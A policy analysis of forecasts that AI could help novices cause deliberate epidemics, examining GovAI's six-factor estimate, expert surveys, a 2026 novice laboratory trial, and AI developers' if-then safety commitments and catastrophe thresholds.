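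Two American reports published in 2025 disagree in a similar way about skill. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the National Academies concluded that AI tools could help design fairly simple things such as toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because the data to train such a tool did not exist. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments were underestimating the danger. They argued that assessors wrongly assumed laboratory skill can't be put into words, and reported that three chatbots released in 2024 could accurately describe a demanding procedure with a known virus.

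The conclusions are compatible because the National Academies mainly asked whether AI could invent a disease, while Brent and McKelvey mainly asked whether it could help someone reproduce one. Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper is more relevant to novices, but its evidence is about what chatbots can explain. To argue that novices could act on those explanations, they cite cases such as Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a large bomb in 2011 without formal training. They chose him as an example because he succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and tried to produce biological weapons, as Amodei notes, but it failed.

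### Acting before the evidence is in

Those who want early precautions answer all these doubts by pointing to the risk of waiting. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for firm evidence may find that the danger has already arrived. Özcan and colleagues apply the second concern to open-weight models, writing that the absence of catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety" and that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake".

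The evidence arrives late. One expert at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models created in 2022. A government that waited for such studies would be relying on tests of models that were three years old.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months. If that gap still held, safeguards on a dangerous closed model would give governments about that long to prepare for an open model with the same abilities.

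Anyone can argue that waiting may be too late, whatever the danger, and the American government argued it about Iraq. The argument has to be weighed against what the precaution gives up. Amodei says that the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect and block answers about biological weapons add close to 5 percent to the cost of running some of its models. The company can switch them off if the fear proves groundless, so it needs very little evidence to justify them. In 2023 he also proposed mandatory tests that he admitted might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which would delay new medicines along with the dangers. A government needs a much better idea of how probable the danger is before it accepts such a slowdown. Amodei's later proposals come closer to matching precautions to the evidence, since he would begin with laws that make companies disclose what they find and add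 stricter ones as the evidence of risk becomes clearer.

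## Numerical forecasts of AI-enabled biological attacks

Amodei expects someone to use an easy way of killing millions eventually, but he doesn't estimate how many people would try each year. Luca Righetti estimates this number in a 2025 report for GovAI. He considers only attacks in which one to five people, acting for no state or terrorist organisation, make and release a contagious virus. He counts the result as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Because he leaves out states, larger groups and diseases that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, he suggests treating his estimate as a lower limit on the biological risk from more capable AI.

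### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti multiplies six numbers.

1. A is the number of people in the world with a given level of training and enough money to try.
2. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a good laboratory.
3. O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside such a laboratory, such as avoiding the police.
4. R is the chance that one of them makes a serious attempt in a given year, meaning at least a month's work.
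5. E is the chance that a virus, once released, causes an epidemic.
6. D is the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else who could afford it. He then imagines AI that has crossed two thresholds, with a randomised trial showing that it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and a panel of security experts judging that it helps novices write satisfactory attack plans. Where he thinks AI would change a number, the table gives today's value followed by the value with AI.

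| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would overcome the obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack each year (A × L × O × R) | 0.60%, then 1.2% | 0.16%, then 3.4% | 0.05%, then 1.0% |

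Among the biologists, about 20,000 people (150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67) could carry out an attack today. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, the annual chance of an attack from this group is 0.6 percent. For all three groups together, the chance is 0.8 percent today and 5.7 percent with AI. Righetti thinks that one release in five would cause an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.16 percent today and 1.1 percent with AI. He reports 0.15 and 1.05 percent.

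Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each estimate applies to people who have passed the earlier steps. Suppose half of all learner drivers pass a theory test and half pass a road test. If the same people pass both, half of all learners get a licence, not a quarter. Righetti warned his reviewers about this error, which makes estimates for long chains of steps too low. He also raised his estimate of O, because people who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably more capable or determined than most.

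### Medians and averages

The same multiplication gives different results with the figures in the report's executive summary. The summary gives 33 percent where the detailed tables give 26, which produces 0.17 percent today and 1.4 percent with AI. The summary also labels O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, although the detailed tables show that the figures are success rates. Following that label still gives 0.17 percent for today but gives 2.4 percent with AI, more than twice Righetti's figure.

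The small remaining gap probably comes from how he handles uncertainty. He gives each number a range, and a computer draws a value from every range and multiplies the values, repeating this 100,000 times. His headline figures are the medians of the results. The ranges are lopsided. For the share of science graduates who could make a virus, his best guess is 1 percent and his range is 0.1 to 4 percent. On a lognormal curve, the skewed shape he mostly uses, the median for that range is the square root of 0.1 × 4, or about 0.63 percent. Half of the draws would then be below 0.63 percent, whereas the hand calculation always uses 1 percent.

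The difference between a median and an average matters much more for deaths. Righetti puts D at 2.5 million, so the calculation by hand gives about 4,000 deaths a year today and 28,000 with AI. He reports 2,000 (90 percent interval 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) because these are also medians. But an expected loss depends on the average. If three death tolls of 100, 1,000 and 100,000 are equally likely, the median is 1,000 and the average is about 34,000. If Righetti's results follow a lognormal curve as wide as his intervals, their averages are about four times his medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year today and nearly 60,000 with AI. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at $8.75 million each, or about $100 billion a year. Using the averages would make that total around four times as large.

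As with the power laws, the averages depend heavily on the worst epidemics. Righetti takes D from the record of natural epidemics, and most of the distributions he compares have averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers these averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

Righetti changes several numbers at once when he adds AI. Changing them one at a time shows how much of the increase depends on each.

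| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (today) | 0.16% |
| AI raises science graduates' laboratory success from 1 to 11 percent | 0.47% |
| It also raises the success of biologists and everyone else | 0.69% |
| Twice as many science graduates and others try | 1.1% |

A laboratory trial of science graduates could measure only the first change, which roughly triples the risk. The other two are Righetti's guesses about people outside the trial and about how many more people would try if they thought they could succeed. The last guess accounts for nearly half of the total increase. One of his reviewers considered raising R but decided that doing so was "too speculative", and two others made a similar point.

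R is also the hardest number to estimate. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years of science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic if they could have caused one, or 0.01 attempts per million people a year. The rate for attempts to assassinate American presidents is about 0.1. His figure for science graduates, 0.03, lies between the two. But an appendix to the same report puts the chance for any given person at about one in a billion a year, or 0.001 per million, and even the top of its range is below 0.03. If that rate applied to everyone except the biologists, and AI doubled it, the hazard would rise from 0.12 to 0.28 percent, instead of from 0.16 to 1.1 percent.

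The public record is a poor guide because the police don't publicise every plot. Righetti gives the example of ricin, which has been involved in about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. He expects R to remain more uncertain than the other numbers, though he thinks government agencies with secret information could estimate it more precisely.

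His figures imply a rate of attempts that agencies could check. If people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, then 20 million science graduates, at 0.03 attempts per million a year, would make a serious attempt about once every 20 months, and everyone else would make about two a year. Nearly all of these would fail, but the police should find some of them. A few years of arrest records would therefore provide more evidence about R than a century without an epidemic.

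Righetti says his estimate for today is wide mainly because of uncertainty about how willing biologists are to attack and how large the worst epidemics would be. His ranges for R among biologists and for D each span a factor of a hundred, whereas his range for O among biologists spans only 2.5. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the hazard today, but with AI, science graduates account for about 60 percent, so their willingness to attack matters most.

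Ability and willingness also multiply each other's effects. In Righetti's simulations, if 10 percent of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, annual deaths would stay below 10,000. If instead one in a million of them tried each year, deaths would stay below 33,000. If both happened, deaths would exceed 100,000.

The evidence for E is the hardest for an outsider to judge. Righetti gets his 20 percent by multiplying three rough guesses (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, which is actually 16 percent), and he withholds some of his reasons because publishing them could help an attacker. Withholding them is sensible, but readers have to take E, one of the six numbers, largely on trust.

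### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) read a draft of GovAI's report and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1 percent today and 0.6 percent with AI, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year (90 percent interval 550 to 250,000). The abstract on GovAI's website gives 0.1 and 0.6 percent as the author's own conclusion, so anyone quoting the forecast needs to say which version they mean.

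The reviewers' agreement with Righetti supports his estimates less than it seems to, because they saw his numbers before choosing their own. He accepted the risk of influencing them so that they could also see his evidence. The reviewers also disagreed widely with each other, which their medians don't show. In several cases, one reviewer's 90 percent interval for a number didn't overlap with another's.

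Medians from a group can also combine into a view that nobody in the group holds, because the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to another. The six experts' median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent a year, while their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. An expert who believed both medians would have to think that AI made epidemics less than half as deadly.

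In a second scenario, AI also helps to discover new viruses. Righetti's estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rises slightly, to 1.3 percent, but his estimate of annual deaths rises to 52,000, mainly because he assumes that such an epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. The experts' median estimates were 0.8 percent and 68,000 deaths.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

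A larger survey is more independent, since its respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent, twice Righetti's estimate for today. The institute set a higher death toll than Righetti did, which should make the probability lower, but it also counted laboratory accidents and attacks by states and large groups, which should make it higher. Righetti thinks accidents may explain part of the difference.

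The experts also estimated the risk under each of 13 hypothetical advances in AI. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The experts' median estimate of the risk in that case was 1.5 percent. The generalists gave similar answers.

After the survey, the institute and SecureBio compared AI with the virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the imagined advances, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

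Read literally, the experts' forecast now puts the risk at 1.5 percent, because the condition they were given has been met. But those who thought the advance was at least five years away may have pictured a much more capable system than the one that achieved it. They may therefore have overestimated how well the test indicates danger, and only asking them again would show whether they have changed their minds.

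It would take about 250 years without an attack to favour a forecast of 0.3 percent a year over one of 1.5 percent by 20 to 1, so events will not soon show which forecast was right.

The survey's result on safeguards is more hopeful. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers also kept their models closed and protected them against users who try to get round the safeguards, and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths a year (0.85 percent of 100,000), worth $8.5 billion at $10 million a life. The true figure would be higher because the epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people. But the estimate assumes that AI enables half of all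 non-experts to make influenza, which no trial has come close to showing.

### What a laboratory trial can tell

The best available evidence about L is a 2026 trial that gave some novices AI and others only the internet. Among the 153 participants, 5.2 percent of those with AI (about four people) completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it (about five). The researchers also pooled the results for the separate tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced novices' chances of success or greatly increased them.

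Even the advantage would barely change Righetti's estimate. Multiplying science graduates' laboratory success by 1.4 raises his estimated hazard from 0.16 to 0.17 percent a year, and multiplying by 2.62 raises it to 0.21 percent. The gain over a whole project could be larger if small advantages on each task added up, but there is no sign of that in the participants' completion rates. The upper end of a rough 95 percent interval for the difference in completion rates is about seven percentage points in favour of AI, below Righetti's threshold of ten.

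The trial's internet-only group may matter as much as its AI group. Righetti assumes that about 1 percent of science graduates could make a virus today, but 6.6 percent of the novices without AI finished the trial's tasks. If those tasks were as hard as the real work, which is doubtful, raising the share of science graduates to 6.6 percent would double today's hazard to about 0.34 percent, even without AI.

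Persistence is one reason for the difference. Righetti estimates that of would-be attackers who put in one month, only a third would continue for three months and only 8 percent for a year. The median respondent in the institute's survey gave a science graduate a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months and a 7 percent chance after a year. The few people who persist would therefore account for most of the successes, and Righetti infers that AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months to make a large difference. A trial can measure how far people get, but not how soon an attacker working alone would give up, because researchers encourage participants to continue.

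The trial is also relevant to the 1.5 percent forecast. By mid-2025, AI could match leading virologists on a written test of diagnosing failed experiments, yet novices who used models from about that time completed no more of the lab work than novices who did not. The 2025 models, at least, evidently did not give beginners an expert's skill in the lab.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

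The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The epidemic in Righetti's forecast is far less extreme than human extinction, but much of the objection also applies to his forecast. Nobody can check it against past epidemics of this kind, because there have been none. His 90 percent interval for the chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year, and replacing one disputed number with another from his own appendix cuts the central estimate by three-quarters. People who read "1 percent" in a headline may not learn any of this. Few of the documents that cited Lugar's survey criticised it.

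Righetti accepts that experts using similar models can reach very different conclusions, but argues that writing the numbers down lets people see where they disagree. The reviewer who thought raising R was too speculative can leave R unchanged, keep the rest of the model and get 0.69 percent with AI. Anyone can do this in Righetti's online calculator. The argument between Lentzos and Amodei would also be easier to follow if each had said how many novices they expected to try and what share of those they expected to succeed.

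The objection is strongest against decisions that depend on where in the range the true risk lies. At $10 million a life, an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people costs $25 trillion. A programme that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of such an epidemic is worth its cost if the annual risk is above 0.008 percent. Righetti's interval for today runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent, so the programme is worth its cost throughout that interval, and also throughout his interval with AI. (The deaths are worldwide, so a country that counted only its own citizens would need a higher risk to justify paying for the programme alone.) A measure that halves the risk but costs $100 billion a year, such as a severe restriction on AI development, breaks even at 0.8 percent. That is above Righetti's estimate for today, a little below his estimate with AI and well inside both intervals, so his forecast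 can support the $1 billion programme but can't settle whether the $100 billion measure is worth its cost.

Righetti similarly recommends specific safeguards that leave most uses of AI alone, which he compares to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. His case depends on the size of the risk, which he ranks against other threats to public health. He expects 14,000 deaths a year with AI. He says this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If an attack were a hundred times less likely, he would expect about 140 deaths a year, and the comparison would fail.

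## If-then commitments based on AI capability

Righetti quantified the danger before he recommended safeguards. AI companies have mostly promised instead to add safeguards if their models reach a certain capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form of the promise. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and if necessary it will delay releasing or developing the model until it does. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

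People can agree to an if-then commitment without agreeing on a forecast for AI. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year will expect the safeguards to follow soon, while someone who thinks no such model will ever exist is agreeing to little more than a series of tests.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons, and it has four parts.

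1. The *threat model* is an account of how the harm would come about. Here, an AI model takes the place of an expert adviser, so many more people become able to produce a weapon.
2. The *capability threshold*, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability that triggers the promise. The model can advise a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise so well that he has a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A footnote suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent.
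3. The *test* shows whether a model has that ability.
4. The *safeguard* has to make determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't do this should not release the model or even store it.

The ideal test would compare novices trying to make and release a real weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or let them consult a human expert to find out where advice helps most. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about biology. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well may still be little help in a laboratory. Testers can also underestimate a model that would do better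 with other prompts or tools, or overestimate one that has memorised the answers. Developers therefore often leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the threshold.

The 10 percent in Karnofsky's footnote is the chance that somebody who tries will succeed. It does not measure how many people try. He accepts that whether any commitment is wise depends on how much risk the weapons pose, then assumes for his example that the benefits exceed the downsides. An estimate of the number of attackers would help justify that assumption.

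### Where a probability could enter

A company could use probabilities when choosing a threshold, judging whether a model has reached it, and deciding how strong the safeguards must be. Three leading developers handle these decisions as follows, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

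| Developer | Threshold for help to non-experts | Judging whether a model has reached it | What the safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using potentially catastrophic weapons | Company analysis of the evidence, with no fixed test | Individuals and small teams don't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe |
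| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | A staff safety group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership | They sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Help to attackers with low or medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Early-warning tests meant to give an alert before the threshold | The company judges the remaining risk acceptable |

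Of the three thresholds, only Google DeepMind's mentions expected harm, which depends on the probability of attack, but the company gives no figure for expected harm. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can identify a plausible route from the AI to a severe harm. That is a test of possibility, similar to the "scientifically plausible mechanism" requirement in the catastrophe version of the precautionary principle, though OpenAI also requires the danger to be measurable and new.

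None of the three companies states how sure it must be that a model has reached a threshold. A company might add safeguards at a 5 percent chance or wait for 50 percent, and an outsider couldn't tell which from its policy. Likelihood appears most clearly in the last column, but "significantly more likely" could mean 10 percent more likely or ten times as likely. Anthropic requires itself to explain, in reports every three to six months, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its judgment ought to change if an attack became a hundred times less likely, although the company doesn't promise to use numbers.

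### Four decisions about biology

Anthropic's early policies sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company had judged that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the biological threshold for the ordinary level, ASL-2. But that model had improved on some weapons-related tasks, so Anthropic began preparing stricter protections for its successor. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had not yet determined whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model's test results "meant that we could not rule out the need" for the higher standard. Some outside testers had also found that Opus 4 behaved in qualitatively different ways from any model they had tested before.

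The new protections included the classifiers that block answers about biological weapons, more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights, and a way for vetted organisations to get exemptions. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate work, and said it might turn the protections off if further study showed that the model didn't need them.

Anthropic presented its use of the higher standard for Opus 4 as a precaution that its policy allowed. But it also said the policy required that standard for any model, such as Opus 4, that it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold. In October 2024, the company had replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was safely below the threshold, so uncertainty about a model's capabilities became a reason to apply safeguards.

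OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer. In the system card, the safety document released with it, OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company still chose "a precautionary approach" and applied the safeguards for its "High" rating.

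Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after more experience of uncertain results. Anthropic (2026) explained that biology had become a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. A laboratory trial the company had supported didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

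The rewrite also changed the "then" half of the promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The newer policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

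Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections against weapons that a science graduate might make with AI's help, whatever its competitors do. Its explicit promises to delay a model now apply only to models that can automate AI research, and only when Anthropic has a clear lead or every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. A model's biological capabilities therefore don't trigger a promised delay, though the company says it may pause in other cases too.

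The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Both can be right. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and suggested that early commitments might include escape clauses in case a less careful rival got close to building a more capable model.

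Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, treats the threshold for known weapons, CB-1, as reached and the threshold for novel ones, CB-2, as not reached. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026, and a model now reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a novel weapon. The weapon must also be capable of causing an event at least as bad as Covid-19. Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic no longer treated CB-1 as an open question, and the doubtful cases now concerned CB-2.

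### "Cannot rule out" as a burden of proof

A developer that adds safeguards unless its tests rule out danger accepts many needless safeguards in order to miss fewer dangerous models. A court makes the opposite choice when it acquits unless the prosecution proves guilt, and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

In a hypothetical example, a company tests 100 models, ten of which could help a novice make a weapon. Of those ten, the tests correctly identify four as dangerous, are inconclusive for five and wrongly clear one. Of the 90 harmless models, the tests correctly clear 60, are inconclusive for 29 and wrongly identify one as dangerous.

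| Rule | Models with safeguards | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards only if the tests show danger | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Add safeguards unless the tests rule danger out | 39 | 30 | 1 |
| Add safeguards to every model | 100 | 90 | 0 |

Requiring safeguards when developers "cannot rule out" danger, rather than only when danger is proven, catches five more dangerous models and puts needless safeguards on 29 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile if a miss does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one model in 100 were dangerous and the tests worked equally well, a miss would have to be about 64 times as harmful as a false alarm.

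Missing a dangerous model raises the chance of an attack but does not make one certain. Suppose that releasing such a model without safeguards raises the annual chance of a $1 trillion attack by 0.1 percentage points. A miss then costs an average of $1 billion a year. If needless safeguards cost $50 million a year, a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. On these figures, the "cannot rule out" rule is worth following if ten models in 100 are dangerous, but not if only one is. If the added risk were a hundred times smaller, a miss would cost $10 million a year and the rule would never be worth following. The phrase "cannot rule out" leaves these judgements unstated, though a company that had done the calculations could use them to defend the rule.

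Taken literally, the rule would also treat all models alike. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire ability, and Schneier complained that worst-case thinkers make their opponents prove a negative. Anthropic avoided this in 2025 by asking only whether a model was *sufficiently far* below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, met that standard and launched under ASL-2. But as models improve, fewer will meet it, and the "if" condition may come to be treated as automatically met for the strongest ones.

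Safeguards also work only if someone can apply them. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models from several countries and was "unable to rule out" that most of them belonged in its yellow zone for biological and chemical risk, which calls for stronger protections and controlled release. Thirteen of the 18 were open models that anyone could already download. For open models, a burden-of-proof rule is useful only before release.

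*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, requires evidence that a model provides material uplift rather than evidence that it doesn't. It sets out in advance who counts as a non-expert, which attacks to consider (those with at least 100 casualties), and how large and statistically reliable an effect has to be. Non-experts then wrote attack plans on paper, some with a model and some with only public tools, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. Some plans written with AI earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

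Fixing the criteria beforehand stops a company from changing them once it has seen the results, and lets outsiders check whether it kept to them. But a small study rarely finds a statistically reliable effect, so a developer can clear a dangerous model by testing too few people. The "cannot rule out" rule instead encourages large studies, because only they can reduce the uncertainty enough to justify removing the safeguards. The inconclusive laboratory trial of 2026 would count as no confirmed uplift under the Amazon researchers' approach, but under Anthropic's it would not rule out the danger.

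### Compared with the one percent doctrine

Cheney reportedly wanted officials to respond to a one percent chance as if it were a certainty. Anthropic did something close to that with Opus 4. It didn't know whether the model had reached the capability threshold, but it applied the protections it would have applied if it were sure the model had. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent.

The resemblance is only in form, because a mistaken response does far less harm here. The classifiers get in the way of some biologists, but they cost little to run, and Anthropic can switch them off far more easily than anyone can end a war. The protections also apply to the company's own product, whereas a mistaken raid harms people who had no say in it.

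The role of evidence also differs. If tests on Opus 4 had come out like those on Sonnet 4, Anthropic would have had no reason to act. The doctrine gave officials no such way to clear a suspect, since Cheney had dismissed analysis as irrelevant. Because Anthropic kept testing, it acted more like the official who sends inspectors than the one who raids every laboratory.

The comparison is weaker for larger responses. Karnofsky's full promise includes stopping development, which would delay medicines and give the lead to competitors who might be less careful. "We could not rule it out" is by itself a poor reason to do that, just as it was a poor reason to invade Iraq. Anthropic's retreat from unilateral pauses fits this reasoning, although the company's stated reasons included competition and government inaction, not a low estimate of the danger. A pause might still be right if the chance of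 attack were high enough, but its supporters would have to argue that the chance is that high.

### From "if" to "now"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a form of argument he found among ethicists writing about nanotechnology. They began by supposing that a technology might exist, then treated the supposition as fact and concluded that the consequences of an improbable future needed immediate attention. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical concern on imagined problems while real ones went unexamined.

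Some AI warnings fit his description. For example, "If a chatbot could teach anyone to start a plague, we must restrict chatbots" calls for action now based only on a supposition. An if-then commitment seems designed to avoid this mistake, because it requires action only once tests find the dangerous capability. A company that tests its models every few months and finds nothing only has to keep testing.

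If-then commitments still make demands in the present, though. Karnofsky values them partly because they make companies prepare before the threshold arrives, and Anthropic said that its policy had forced several teams to hire heavily to have ASL-3 protections ready. A buffer makes the trigger come earlier, and a "cannot rule out" rule requires action before the "if" has come true. Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 without finding that it could significantly help a novice, which is close to the substitution that Nordmann objected to.

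A defender can answer that Nordmann was writing about technologies that nobody had built, while Opus 4 existed and had outperformed its predecessor on relevant tests. Preparation also makes sense when safeguards take longer to build than the next model does. Neither answer addresses Nordmann's worry about misplaced attention. Karnofsky himself says that the dangers most discussed today may not turn out to be the important ones, though he expects some measures, such as protecting model weights, to help against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

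### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to make the "if" depend partly on probability again. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might forbid a model from raising the chance of a specified loss by more than a set number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are more principled, but a company can test a model's abilities much more reliably than it can estimate risk. Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend setting a risk threshold, using it to help choose the capability threshold, and relying mainly on the latter for everyday decisions.

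Suppose a government decides that no model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic. Suppose also that one in 1,000 attempts to make and release a virus succeeds today, and that one in five releases causes an epidemic. How far a model may raise the success rate then depends on how many people make a serious attempt each year.

| Serious attempts each year | Highest success rate the limit allows |
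|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 percent |
| 1 | 0.6 percent |
| 1 every ten years | 5.1 percent |

In the first row, a model that raised the success rate to 0.15 percent would add 0.05 percentage points to each of ten attempts, or 0.5 points in total, and a fifth of that is 0.1 points. Karnofsky's suggested tripwire, a success rate above 10 percent, is too high in every row. A model at that tripwire would bring the annual chance of an epidemic to about 18 percent with ten attempts a year, and to about 0.2 percent with one attempt every ten years.

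If an attack were a hundred times less likely, a capability threshold that a company derived this way would move, so it would pass that test. The company could then use evidence about attackers, such as arrests, directly in setting the threshold. The weakness is that uncertainty in the estimate carries over to the threshold. A hundredfold disagreement about attempts changes the permitted success rate 34-fold, and GovAI's own forecast had a range that wide for biologists' willingness to attack. Koessler and colleagues accept that the estimates are unreliable, so they don't want companies to base decisions directly on them. They also think that regulators have more right than companies to say how much risk the public should bear.

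### What counts as a catastrophe

A commitment needs a definition of the harm it is meant to prevent, and these definitions differ widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering the largest developers, sets a much lower threshold for that harm than OpenAI does. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, gives no numerical threshold.

| Source | The harm | How likelihood enters |
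|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The route to the harm must be plausible |
| Anthropic's policy, in general | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilising of global systems | Reports on the overall level of risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
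| EU Code of Practice | Attacks or accidents with such weapons, including through much lower barriers for attackers | Developers must estimate probability and severity |

An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under the California law but fall far below OpenAI's threshold. Covid-19, Anthropic's yardstick for novel weapons, caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths by 2022, at least 140,000 times the number in the California law. Two organisations can therefore both promise to prevent catastrophic biological attacks and have very different events in mind. Because smaller attacks are more likely, applying the probability of a "catastrophe" under one definition to another repeats the confusion over "major" attacks in Lugar's survey. Anthropic states that its policy doesn't use the California definition, which it addresses in separate documents.

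SB 53 also leaves the choice of capability thresholds to developers. It requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use and follow their own frameworks, so the state can enforce if-then commitments that began as voluntary promises. This could also tempt companies to promise less. The law's definition counts AI's help with a biological weapon only if it is "expert-level", and it excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so applying it involves comparing AI's help with what is on the internet.

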